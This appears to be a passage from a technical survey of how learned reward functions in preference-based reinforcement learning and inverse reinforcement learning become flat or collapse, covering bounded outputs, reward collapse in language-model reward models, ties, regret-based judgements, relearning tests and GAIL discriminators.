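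4. At b = H the slope of this function is −1 + 4σ(−2H). If the slope is positive there, concavity implies that b = H is the best choice. This happens when σ(−2H) exceeds 1/4, that is, when H is below ln(3)/2, or about 0.55.

Below that threshold, the best rewards for A, B, C and D are H, H, −H and −H. The fitted reward therefore takes only two values, although the judge ranked A above B and C above D without hesitation. It gives each option in those two pairs a 50% chance of being preferred, but the wider margins on the other four pairs lower the training loss by more than these ties raise it.

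| Output range | Best rewards for A, B, C, D | Gap between A and B as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (sigmoid) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0% |
| −1 to 1 (tanh) | 1, 0.60, −0.60, −1 | 20% |
| −2 to 2 | 2, 0.79, −0.79, −2 | 30% |
| −5 to 5 | 5, 1.68, −1.68, −5 | 33% |

Only the width of the range matters, so a sigmoid output counts as H = 0.5 and falls below the threshold. Training pushes A and B together towards 1, though a sigmoid never reaches it. Tanh keeps A and B 0.4 apart, which is enough for a policy to learn from. With a wide range, the rewards are almost evenly spaced again. Multiplying the rewards by a constant inside the loss changes the spacing in the same way as widening the range.

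The flattening also depends on the number of answers ranked per prompt. With a sigmoid output, the optimal rewards for six ranked answers are 1, 1, 0.85, 0.15, 0 and 0, while for two they are 1 and 0. If each answer in a dataset appears in a single pair and the network can memorise the dataset, training therefore pushes the reward for every preferred answer towards 1 and for every rejected answer towards 0. A mediocre answer that beat a terrible one then gets about the same reward as an excellent answer that beat a good one.

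Saturation also makes such mistakes hard to correct. Where tanh outputs 0.995, its slope is about 0.01. If two answers both score 0.995, a new comparison between them produces a gradient of size 0.5 on the margin, but only about 1% of it reaches the weights below the tanh.

A limit on the reward at each step matters less when comparing clips of behaviour, because the loss compares their total rewards. With tanh outputs, a 50-step clip can have a total anywhere between −50 and 50. Two such clips can have a margin of 10 if their rewards differ by an average of 0.2 per step. For clips of this length, the limit alone therefore creates little pressure to push every step's reward towards −1 or 1.

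### Which systems limit their rewards

Tanh outputs are common in work on simulated robots. *PEBBLE* (2021), which trains such robots from comparisons, uses three reward networks and limits their outputs with tanh for stability. Its clips are 50 steps long in walking and running tasks and 10 steps long in object-manipulation tasks. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) builds on the same design. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) also uses three networks with tanh outputs, and *PREDILECT* (2024) puts tanh on the last layer of a single network. The code in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers tanh as an option.

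It can be unclear which final function a paper used. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one that scales the reward to between 0 and 1, and says that it may bias the learned reward. But its list of settings gives a ReLU for one group of tasks and no final function for the others. A ReLU returns 0 for every negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so it has no upper limit and can produce a plateau only at 0. Its slope there is exactly zero, so a comparison between two states on the plateau can't update the network.

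Other systems rescale the rewards. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) divides each reward network's output by its standard deviation. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) does the same for its neural network baseline, then shifts the rewards so that the largest or the smallest is 0. Rescaling changes the size of the gaps between rewards but not their proportions, so a two-valued reward stays two-valued.

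Reward models for language usually put no limit on the reward. In the standard design, as Hong and colleagues describe it, the reward is a linear function of the language model's last hidden state. The danger for these models is that margins on easy pairs grow without limit.

### Reward collapse

The best rewards in the table above depend only on the range and the number of answers, not on the prompt. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (Song, Cai and colleagues, 2023) proves this as a theorem and calls the phenomenon reward collapse. Every prompt ends up with the same distribution of rewards, though the rewards do not shrink to a single value.

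In their setting the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a judge ranks n answers to each prompt. Training maximises the sum of

U(reward of the higher-ranked answer − reward of the lower-ranked answer)

over all pairs and all prompts. The function U is the utility function. Developers normally use U(z) = log σ(cz) for some constant c, which with c = 1 is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed.

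For a given U and n, a single set of rewards maximises the sum for any prompt, so a flexible enough network can maximise the total by giving that set to every prompt. The theorem also covers networks that only come close to the maximum, assuming that U is strictly increasing and strongly concave (its curvature is at least some μ > 0 everywhere). If the total over the dataset is within μnε²/2 of its maximum, then every answer's reward is within ε of the best reward for its rank, apart from a constant shift that may differ between prompts. This is because moving one prompt's rewards a distance d from the best set, ignoring such shifts, lowers that prompt's sum by at least nμd²/2.

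Song and colleagues object to this outcome because a network that has fitted the rankings closely distributes rewards the same way for different kinds of prompt. Short stories about your best friend can be of any quality, so their rewards should be spread over the range. If the prompt asks for the capital of New Zealand, answers are either right or wrong, and the rewards should be near 1 or 0.

The shape they share depends on U. In the table below, the rewards for four answers come from maximising the sum directly. The last column uses the paper's theorems about large numbers of answers, and the two percentages come from putting the function into its formula.

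| Utility function | Best rewards for four answers | With very many answers |
|---|---|---|
| z | 1, 1, 0, 0 | half at 1, half at 0 |
| log σ(z) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | at least 35% at each end |
| log σ(4z) | 1, 0.70, 0.30, 0 | at least 3.5% at each end |
| log z | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 | over the whole range, denser near the ends |
| −1/z | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 | evenly over the whole range |

With U(z) = z, the sum for four answers is 3r(A) + r(B) − r(C) − 3r(D). It is largest when A and B get 1 and C and D get 0, so maximizing it leaves no gap between A and B. With U(z) = −1/z, the utility falls sharply as two rewards get closer, so maximizing it pushes them apart. Song and colleagues compare the rewards to electrons repelling one another along a line. The usual log-sigmoid lies between these extremes, and the value of c determines which one it is closer to.

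In their first experiment, Song and colleagues trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 128 Stack Exchange questions, each with five ranked answers. Over ten passes through the data, the questions' reward distributions converged. With only 1,280 pairs, the network could easily memorise the rankings, which is the situation the theorem describes. Stopping training earlier avoids the collapse, but they consider the stopping point arbitrary and warn that the model may then miss other important features.

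They propose choosing U to suit the prompt, with U(z) = z for closed questions, U(z) = −1/z for open-ended ones, and the log-sigmoid for prompts that mix the two. Annotators or a language model could rate how open-ended each prompt is.

A second experiment tested this on artificial data, where the true reward was an answer's length in words. Each of the 8,192 training questions had eight answers and an added sentence stating the question's type. For one type, the answer lengths were spread almost evenly from 10 to 80 words, and for the other they clustered around 30 and 60. With the log-sigmoid, scaled by 4, the learned rewards for both types converged to the same distribution, with the two best answers at 1 and the two worst at 0. With the prompt-aware choice, the two types had different reward distributions, on both the training questions and 16 test questions. Song and colleagues leave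 open how much such a reward model would improve a language model trained on it.

The remedy fits the overall shape of the rewards to the prompt's type but not to the share of good answers, a weakness that the experiment could not reveal. The best rewards are symmetric around 0.5 for all of these functions, and z always puts half the answers at 0. If seven of eight answers correctly name Wellington and a judge ranks all eight without ties, at least three correct answers get 0.

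### Ties and coarse labels

If the judge could declare the seven correct answers equal, training would push the reward model to give them the same reward. A tie counts as half a vote for each answer, so its loss is smallest when the two rewards are equal. When the rewards differ by m, the gradient pushes them together with strength |σ(m) − 0.5|. If a judge calls every pair equal, a constant reward minimizes the loss.

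Training on a tie pushes the rewards of the two answers together, which is right if they are equally good. But a judge may also declare a tie because the difference is too small to notice, and small differences add up. Suppose the true qualities of A, B, C and D are 2.7, 1.8, 0.9 and 0, and the judge calls a tie whenever two answers differ by less than 1. If the judge compares only neighbours (A with B, B with C, C with D), every comparison is a tie and the fitted reward is constant, although A is far better than D.

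If the judge compares all six pairs, the three ties limit how far the three wins push the rewards apart, so the optimal rewards are finite. They are about 2.8, 2.0, 0.7 and 0, close to the true qualities. Multiplying the qualities and the judge's threshold by ten would give the same fit, so the ties restore the rough proportions of the qualities but not their scale. Whether ties flatten a reward therefore depends on which other pairs the dataset contains.

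Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat ties more strictly in the noiseless version of EARS, where each tie becomes an equation that the weights must satisfy exactly. With ten features, ten independent ties would force every weight to zero, making the reward constant.

Coarse labels lose distinctions before training begins. Suppose a judge marks answers A and B as acceptable and C and D as unacceptable, and a developer builds preference pairs from these marks. The only possible pairs are A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D, so A and B have identical records, as do C and D. If each answer has its own score and all the scores start out equal, training gives A and B one score and C and D a lower one, whatever range of scores is allowed.

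Judges can also decline to answer, as one of the simulated judges in *B-Pref* does when neither clip shows enough of the desired behaviour. The dataset then has no comparisons between two failures, and so no direct evidence of which came closer to success. At the start of training, a policy may produce only failures, so it needs a reward that distinguishes between them.

### Pairs that nobody compared

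Suppose one judge compares answer A with C and another compares B with D. Neither comparison determines how A ranks against B. The reward model will still score both A and B, and the difference between their scores will depend on how the network generalises from other prompts.

An indirect comparison helps less than it seems to when the preferences are strong. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example that fits the four answers. In the data, A beats D 99% of the time and B beats D 98% of the time, and nobody compares A with B. The Bradley–Terry model implies that A would beat B 67% of the time. Now let two reward models learn slightly different values for A against D, 99.99% and 98.01%, while both learn the correct value for B against D. The model with 98.01% puts A and B level, at 50%. The model with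 99.99% gives A a 99.5% chance of beating B. (The paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

The cause is again saturation. A 98.01% probability that A wins corresponds to a margin of 3.9 and a 99.99% probability to a margin of 9.2, but the losses on a pair that A wins differ by only 0.02. Chance differences in training can therefore determine whether a reward model is nearly flat between A and B or changes sharply.

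The choice of pairs also affects the reward margin between answers that judges did compare. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a Bradley–Terry reward implicitly compares an answer with the other answers in the training data, so the reward depends on the policy that wrote those answers. If the judge who errs 10% of the time compares only A and B, the best-fitting margin between them is ln 9, or about 2.2. When C and D are added to the comparisons, that margin falls to 1.3, although the judge's opinion of A and B has not changed.

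This effect disappears if the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited, because the same rewards then fit every mixture of pairs. Munos and colleagues avoid it by training a model that takes two answers as input and predicts the preference between them, without scoring each answer separately.

### Tree-structured rewards

Some reward functions are flat by design. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) replaces the neural network with a binary tree so that people can read the reward. Each branching point tests one number that describes the state or action, for example whether a position is at least 6. The tests lead to a leaf, which assigns a single reward. Each leaf covers a box in the space of states and actions, so the reward is constant inside each box and jumps at the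 edges.

In the corridor, a tree that only tests whether the cell is 6 or higher has two leaves and produces the two-valued reward described earlier. Giving each cell a different reward would take ten leaves.

The algorithm first estimates how good each labelled episode is as a whole. It converts each label into a difference in quality, using a normal distribution where the Bradley–Terry model uses a sigmoid. A label of exactly 1 would imply an infinite difference, the same problem that separable data causes. Bewley and Lecue therefore keep labels at least a small distance ε from 0 and 1. With ε = 0.05, every unanimous judgement implies the same difference of 1.64, whether the better episode won narrowly or by a wide margin.

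The algorithm then spreads each episode's quality evenly over its steps. A leaf's reward is the average quality per step of the labelled episodes, weighted by the number of steps each spends in the leaf. Two leaves get the same reward if good and bad episodes pass through them in the same proportions, even if only one leaf matters for the task. The algorithm refines the tree by repeatedly making the split that most improves the fit to the labelled episodes, until the tree reaches a maximum number of leaves. Differences that don't show up in those episodes remain inside a single leaf.

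Bewley and Lecue nevertheless report that agents learned successfully from such rewards in four benchmark tasks, alongside some failures. At each step, an agent receives the reward of the box it is in. If some of its attempts spend longer in the better boxes than others, their total rewards differ, and the agent can learn from those differences even though the reward has no slope inside any box.

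## Comparing stretches of behaviour

When people compare clips of behaviour, which researchers call trajectory segments, training has to turn each judgement into rewards for single steps. The summed formula spreads the judgement evenly. If each kind of step has its own adjustable reward, the derivative of the loss with respect to one of those rewards, for a pair with margin m, is

−(1 − σ(m)) × (times the step occurs in the preferred clip − times it occurs in the rejected clip)

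Training raises the reward for steps that occur more often in preferred clips and lowers it for steps that occur more often in rejected ones. If a robot walks well for 49 steps, stumbles on the 50th, and the clip is rejected, training lowers the reward for all 50 steps by the same amount. Only other comparisons, in which the good steps appear without the stumble, can raise the reward for those steps again. Training does not directly change the reward for steps that appear equally often in both clips or in no clip, though a neural network will still assign unseen steps some value by generalising from others.

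Whether the result is flat depends on what people judge when they compare two clips, and on which clips they see.

### Partial return and regret

The summed formula assumes that people judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. The alternative that Knox and colleagues proposed is regret, the amount by which the clip falls short of optimal behaviour. Every action has an optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. The regret of a clip is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed. If actions have certain outcomes, this equals

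regret = V*(first state) − (partial return + V*(last state))

where V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can still collect from state s. Regret takes into account where the clip starts and where it ends, and partial return ignores both.

In the corridor, every step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is in cell 10, so V* is −5 in cell 5, −3 in cell 7 and −7 in cell 3. The table compares two-step clips that start in cell 5. Its last two columns give the chance that a judge prefers each clip to the one where the agent walks left twice.

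| Moves from cell 5 | Partial return | Regret | Preferred, by partial return | Preferred, by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | −2 | 0 | 50% | 98% |
| one move each way | −2 | 2 | 50% | 88% |
| left, left | −2 | 4 | 50% | 50% |

If people judge by partial return, comparisons between clips that miss the goal are coin flips. With unlimited data, the fitted reward must then give all these clips the same total, T, which makes it constant:

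1. From cell 1, the agent can bump into the left wall twice. That clip repeats one kind of step, so a bump is worth T/2.
2. The agent can also bump once and then step right. The total is again T, so stepping right from cell 1 is worth T/2 as well.
3. The same argument, repeated cell by cell, gives T/2 to every other step except the one into the goal.

A two-step clip that reaches the goal on its last step also has a partial return of −2, so comparing such clips gives the final step the same constant reward. The partial return differs only for clips that reach the goal before their last step. If the agent steps from cell 9 into the goal and the unused second step counts as 0, the clip totals −1. Judges prefer it to the others 73% of the time, and these comparisons determine the level of the constant.

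The constant reward is correct here, because the true reward is also −1 everywhere. As before, an agent can learn from it only if reaching the goal ends the episode.

When judges choose at random, a reward fitted to limited data will vary slightly rather than be perfectly flat. If 100 judges compare two equally good clips, a split of 55 to 45 would be unremarkable, and the fitted margin between the clips' rewards would be 0.2. A policy can learn to pursue such differences, but because they arise by chance, doing so won't reliably improve its behaviour.

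If people judge by regret instead, their judgements depend on each step's optimal advantage, which is 0 for a step right and −2 for a step left (or −1 for bumping into the wall). Fitting the summed formula to these judgements recovers those values, up to a constant. Apart from the bump, the learned function has only two values, but it gives the good move a higher value than the bad one in every cell.

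In the earlier example of seven-move episodes with a reward only in cell 8, the policy gradient was 0.027 when the agent moved right half the time. If the reward is instead 0 for each step right and −2 for each step left, the gradient is 3.5, ignoring the wall. The chance that all eight episodes in a batch have the same total reward falls from about 94% to about 1 in 16,000.

This benefit requires a reward model that can distinguish a step right from a step left. Many reward networks see only the current state. Suppose people compare one-step clips by regret, the clips start in any of cells 1 to 9 with either direction equally likely, and the network sees only the cell that the agent enters. The agent enters each of cells 2 to 8 from the left half the time and from the right half the time. These seven cells then have identical records of wins and losses, so the best fit gives them the same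 reward. Cell 1 gets a lower reward, and cells 9 and 10, which the agent can enter only by moving right, get a higher one. The result is a plateau seven cells wide, although every judge favoured progress towards the goal. (This calculation does not come from a published paper.)

### What the two kinds of judgement can determine

Knox and colleagues prove that if clips are judged by regret, the judgements over all pairs of clips of a given length determine which policies are optimal. A clip has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. The clips that never rank below another are therefore exactly those with only optimal actions, and together they contain every optimal action in every state. The proof holds even for a judge who never errs, because it doesn't rely on information from mistakes.

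For partial return they give counterexamples, one of which depends on the length of the clips. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an agent can give up at once for a reward of −10 or leave by a two-step route. If each step of the route gives −4, the route is better, with a total of −8. If each step gives −6, the total is −12 and giving up is better. With one-step clips, an error-free judge who compares partial returns prefers a step of the route to giving up in both cases, because −4 and −6 are both higher than −10. Longer clips would solve the problem in this example, but it recurs for any fixed clip length if the route is long enough.

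### How people actually judge

To find out which account describes people better, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, which also ends the episode. Each move loses 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. They recruited 143 people online, taught them these values as dollar amounts, and asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. After they removed people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, 1,812 judgements from 50 people remained.

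Regret predicted the judgements better. Its average loss on unseen judgements was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The choice a person actually made typically had a probability of about 57% under regret and 54% under partial return, so neither predicts individual choices well. The change in V* over a clip also influenced people's choices when the difference in partial return stayed the same, which partial return alone can't explain.

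The learned rewards differed more sharply. When Knox and colleagues learned rewards from their first 1,437 judgements, the partial-return assumption always led to policies worse than random ones, while the regret assumption always led to near-optimal policies. This comparison put partial return at a disadvantage, because the team had deliberately chosen many pairs for which the two assumptions predict different preferences. They then added 375 judgements to help the partial-return model. With the full dataset, both methods reached near-optimal performance, but with small subsets the regret method did so more often.

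A constant reward does not fully explain why policies do worse than random. If all policies tied, choosing among the tied actions at random would perform like a random policy. The undetermined value of the constant could do more harm. If it were positive, the van would keep driving forever to collect the learned reward at each step, incurring the true penalty for every move.

The experiment's evidence for regret comes from one small game and from people who knew the rewards and had practised. Judging by regret also requires people to recognise good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. Knox and colleagues made the best route hard to find from most cells so that people would sometimes misjudge it, and regret still fitted their preferences better.

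### Mistaking optimal advantage for reward

Most software is written as if people judge by partial return. If they judge by regret instead, the software learns an approximation of the optimal advantage and then uses it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) analyses the consequences.

Without approximation error, the mistake is harmless. The best action in every state has an optimal advantage of 0, so the highest total reward an agent can collect from any state is also 0. An action's long-term value therefore equals its immediate reward, since the best total that can follow it is 0. The optimal policies pick an action with a reward of 0 in every state, and these same policies are optimal for the true reward. This holds for any discount factor (the weight given to future rewards).

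The optimal advantage is the true reward transformed by potential-based shaping, which moves information about future reward into the present step. Knox and colleagues tested whether this speeds up learning in 100 small grid worlds. They fitted an approximate advantage to 100,000 error-free simulated judgements and used it as the reward for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action. Q-learning needed fewer samples with this reward than with the true one. Choosing the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, without any reinforcement learning, worked even better.

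The approximation causes trouble when the best action in a state no longer scores exactly 0. This can easily happen, because comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine the constant added to every value. In the corridor, if all the learned values are too high by 1.5, a step right gives +1.5 and a step left gives −0.5. An agent gains 1 each time it steps right and back again, so in an undiscounted task it does best to pace forever instead of reaching the goal. If the values are too low by 1.5, it still heads for the goal. But in a task where the best behaviour is to keep going, values that are too low can make the agent end the episode as soon as possible.

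The highest total reward of any loop, meaning a stretch of behaviour that starts and ends in the same state, determines whether the policy tries to end the episode. If that total is positive, the policy avoids ending the episode, and if it is negative, the policy seeks an ending. Knox and colleagues report that, over 1,080 runs, this rule was highly predictive of when reinforcement learning on the learned function would do better or worse than choosing the highest-scoring action, a choice that adding a constant to the function can't change. They could not say in advance what the loop totals would be.

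One remedy is to let clips run past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for every step after it. These steps supply a fixed reference point, as in the corridor clip that reaches the goal early. In 30 random grid worlds, adding such clips moved the highest learned value in each state closer to 0 and greatly improved the policies obtained by using the learned function as a reward. The values still did not reach 0, so some arbitrary bias for or against ending the episode remained.

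This may explain why software that assumes partial return often works well even though people seem to judge differently. In the corridor, such software would learn a flat reward from judgements based on partial return, but it would learn a reward that guides every step from judgements based on regret.

Language models are a special case because the clip is usually one answer. Developers typically learn a reward from single answers and then maximise it one answer at a time, ignoring all later turns even in long conversations. Knox and colleagues argue that this is hard to justify if the learned function is a reward, but makes sense if it is an optimal advantage, since the best action is then the one with the highest immediate score. The procedure is the same under either interpretation, so its success doesn't show which one is right.

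### Changing how people judge

Researchers can also try to change people's judgements to fit the formula. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes several experiments that did this with the delivery game. In one, the interface showed the partial return or the regret of each clip. In another, with ten people in each group, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities before giving their judgements. Both methods moved judgements towards the intended quantity.

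Judgements that fit the assumed model more closely did not always produce a better reward. Judgements from people who had learned to calculate regret led to near-optimal policies more often than those from an untrained group. People who had learned to calculate partial return followed it closely, yet software that assumed partial return learned poor rewards from their judgements. The researchers attribute this to limits on what partial-return judgements can determine. In the corridor, for example, judges who follow partial return faithfully choose at random for most pairs.

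The training carried over only partly to a new game with a spaceship. People trained on partial return still shifted towards it, but people trained on regret did not shift measurably. The regret-trained group reported more trouble concentrating and following the method, and the researchers suspect fatigue. The untrained group's judgements were already close to regret, which left less room for improvement. In this game, both trained groups' judgements led to near-optimal policies more often than the untrained group's.

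Rewording the question takes less effort. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked about immediate outcomes or about better decision-making. With nine people per group, the outcome question shifted judgements slightly towards partial return. The decision-making question produced a smaller shift towards regret, which was not statistically significant. Rewards learned with either alternative led to near-optimal policies more often than those learned with the neutral wording. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the decision-making question gave mixed results. These groups are too small to show that a better question would reliably prevent a flat reward.

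### Behaviour that nobody compared

Even perfect judgements constrain the reward only for behaviour that appears in the clips. The clips usually come from the policy that trains alongside the reward model, so they show less unskilled behaviour as the policy improves. If the agent in the corridor already walks right from cell 7 in every clip people compare, the comparisons don't constrain the reward in cells 1 to 4.

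The policy that trains alongside the reward may never need that information again, but a new policy will. A relearning test checks for this problem by freezing the learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) applies the test to HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run forwards. The true reward combines forward speed with a penalty for large actions. Simulated judges chose between clips according to the Bradley–Terry model, using each clip's partial return under the true reward.

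Each reward-learning run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread evenly over 50 rounds. The policy that supplied the clips, called the sampler, trained for either 1 million or 8 million steps in total, or 20,000 or 160,000 steps between rounds. For each budget, McKinney and colleagues did ten reward-learning runs and trained five new policies on each learned reward, giving 50 relearning runs.

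The longer training budget produced better samplers but worse relearned policies, as measured by the true reward. Evaluating only the samplers would have suggested that more training had improved the learned reward.

McKinney and colleagues plotted the clips from an example dataset for each budget. With 8 million steps, the clips were concentrated at high true rewards, while with 1 million they covered the range more evenly. With the longer budget, the sampler probably gets past clumsy running within a few rounds of about 40 comparisons each. The researchers suggest that the reward network then overfits to good running and guides an untrained agent poorly. They did not test this hypothesis separately, for example by adding clips of clumsy running to the 8-million-step datasets.

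Poor guidance could mean that the learned reward is flat over everything an agent does early in training, or that it slopes towards the wrong behaviour. Relearning would fail in either case. The reported settings put no sigmoid or tanh on the network's output, so saturation at a fixed limit is unlikely to cause a flat reward. McKinney and colleagues also rescaled the learned reward during relearning, which would enlarge a small slope. For flatness to make relearning fail, the slope would therefore have to be small relative to the noise in the reward.

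### High values in unvisited rooms

McKinney and colleagues used a simpler task, "stay inside", in which they could look at the whole learned reward. A wall with a two-cell gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside room and an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. Each run used 2,500 comparisons of 30-step clips, a tenth of them from initial random behaviour, and they repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

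With a single reward network, some relearned policies did substantially better than their samplers, and almost as many did substantially worse, with true returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearned policy did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five, so the difference appeared only in the relearning test.

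This happened because single networks gave some cells in the outside room higher rewards than any cell inside, as maps of the learned rewards showed. Samplers spent most of their time inside, so the clips covered the outside room poorly. The networks received each cell as a separate input. If no comparison includes a cell, the weights attached to its input stay at their random starting values, so its reward can be high or low by accident. Averaging five networks makes extreme accidental rewards less likely.

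The relearned policies failed because the learned reward had peaks in the wrong places, so these failures are not evidence of plateaus. For this task, McKinney and colleagues calculated the relearned policy directly from the learned reward, without trial and error. Such a calculation can find a high reward on the far side of a wide flat region that an exploring agent might never cross.

In a 10-by-10 grid with a single rewarding corner, relearned policies improved and then levelled off as the sampler's training budget grew. The learned reward drifted further from the true one after about 400,000 steps, but this did not harm the resulting policies. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small environment the sampler either finds the best policy for the learned reward or fails to explore at all, so the gradual decline seen in HalfCheetah is unlikely.

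Poor coverage can also hurt the policy that trains alongside the reward model. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that reward models are reliable on behaviour similar to their training clips but less so on new behaviour that the policy tries. Errors close to the current policy do the most direct damage because they determine its next update. Their method steers exploration towards poorly sampled behaviour near the current policy and collects comparisons of both familiar and unfamiliar clips. It made better use of the feedback than existing methods on a range of simulated control tasks. An unreliable reward near the policy might be flat or point the wrong way, and more comparisons there would help in either case.

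To find out whether HalfCheetah's relearning failures involve a plateau, one would have to record both the learned and the true reward while a new policy trains. If the learned reward rises while the true reward stays low, the learned reward is steering the policy in the wrong direction. If both stay low, a plateau is possible, but a badly tuned learning algorithm would give the same result. Training the same algorithm on the true reward could rule that out. One could then use the frozen reward model to score clips from early in the policy's training. On a plateau, clips that differ clearly in true reward would get almost the same learned reward.

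## Rewards learned from demonstrations

A constant reward fits any demonstrations, because when every way of behaving earns the same total, the expert's way is as good as any other. Preferences can rule out a constant reward, since it predicts that judges will split evenly between two clips, and they may clearly prefer one.

### The reward that fits everything

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call this problem degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem that describes this set. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

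(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the long-term value of each state for an agent that follows π. The inequality therefore means that no action leads to better states, on average, than the one the policy takes. With a constant reward c, every state has the value c/(1 − γ), so all actions tie and the inequality holds for every policy. (The theorem assumes that episodes never end. If they can end, a constant reward favours longer or shorter ones.)

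A constant reward fits the expert's behaviour in every environment, so watching the same expert in more environments doesn't rule it out, though it does narrow down the other candidates. Amin and Singh show that if researchers can design the environments freely, a small number of them determines any non-constant reward up to scale and an added constant. They exclude constant rewards by definition, because an agent with a constant reward may behave in any way.

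### Choosing the widest margin

Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one excludes the constant reward but, as the online summary *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out, not rewards arbitrarily close to zero. Dividing a valid reward by a million leaves the same policy optimal. Ng and Russell instead choose the reward that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as widely as possible. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe adding a limit on the rewards to this objective, which stops the margin from growing forever, and an optional penalty on their total size, which favours rewards that are zero in most states.

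Suppose the expert in the corridor always walks right and stays in cell 10 forever, the discount factor is 0.9, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The method maximises the total difference in long-term value between stepping right and stepping left, minus the penalty. The results below were calculated for this example and do not come from a published paper.

| Weight of the penalty | Selected reward |
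|---|---|
| 0 | −1 in cells 1 to 8, 1 in cells 9 and 10 |
| 1 | −1 in cells 1 to 7, 0 in cells 8 and 9, 1 in cell 10 |
| 3 | 0 in cells 1 to 9, 1 in cell 10 |
| 12 | 0 everywhere |

With only two actions, the objective is linear in each cell's reward apart from the penalty, so every reward ends up at a limit or at zero. Without a penalty, the learned reward takes only two values. A moderate penalty produces a plateau nine cells wide, and a heavy one makes the reward constant again.

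The plateau does satisfy Ng and Russell's criterion. An algorithm with a map of the corridor can calculate that cell 9 is worth more than cell 8, and cell 8 more than cell 7, because each is closer to the goal. An agent that learns by trial and error gets no such information until it first reaches cell 10.

### Maximum entropy

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning models the expert differently. It assumes that the expert maximises total reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Such an expert usually takes good actions but sometimes takes worse ones, and how often it takes each action provides information about the reward.

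If the reward were constant in episodes of fixed length, the expert would have only the entropy bonus to maximise and would choose all actions equally often. So if the expert favours one action, the reward can't be constant. For a single choice between two actions, how often the expert takes each one determines the gap between their rewards, by the same formula as in the Bradley–Terry model. As in that model, no finite gap fits an expert who always makes the same choice.

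Plateaus survive, because the expert's behaviour leaves open when the reward arrives. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives all the rewards that fit a policy π:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(next state)]

ν can be any function that is zero at the end of the episode, and both ν and the reward may change from step to step.

Suppose an expert in cell 8 has two moves left and earns 3 for arriving in cell 10 and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Under the maximum-entropy model, the expert steps right from cell 8 about 91% of the time. Setting ν to zero gives another reward that fits the same behaviour. Under this reward, the first step earns −0.09 if it goes right and −2.45 if it goes left. No number of demonstrations in this environment could distinguish it from the original reward, which is flat over the first move because a step in either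 direction earns 0.

Researchers can restrict the reward to depend only on the state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that the expert's policy then determines the reward up to a constant, provided the environment's states are suitably linked. If the expert's own reward has a plateau, the learned reward has the same plateau.

The fitting procedure can also leave flat regions. It repeatedly finds the best policy for the current reward, then raises the reward for features that appear more often in the expert's behaviour than in the policy's and lowers it for features that appear less often. If each state has its own adjustable reward, the rewards stay near their starting values in states that the expert and the policy visit equally often, or that both hardly ever visit.

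### Rewards from a classifier

Finding the best policy again after every change to the reward takes a lot of computation. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which avoids this by alternating small updates to a policy and a discriminator. The policy receives more reward for behaviour that the discriminator rates as more likely to be the expert's.

Let D(x) be the probability that the discriminator assigns to the expert for a piece of behaviour x, such as a state and an action. (Ho and Ermon reverse the labels.) Let e(x) and l(x) be the densities of x in the expert's and the learner's behaviour. The discriminator trains on equal amounts of both, so at each x it maximises

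e(x) log D(x) + l(x) log(1 − D(x))

The derivative with respect to D(x) is e(x)/D(x) − l(x)/(1 − D(x)). Setting it to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

D*(x) = e(x) / (e(x) + l(x))

The expression is concave in D(x), so this is a maximum. If the expert shows some behaviour three times as often as the learner does, D* is 0.75.

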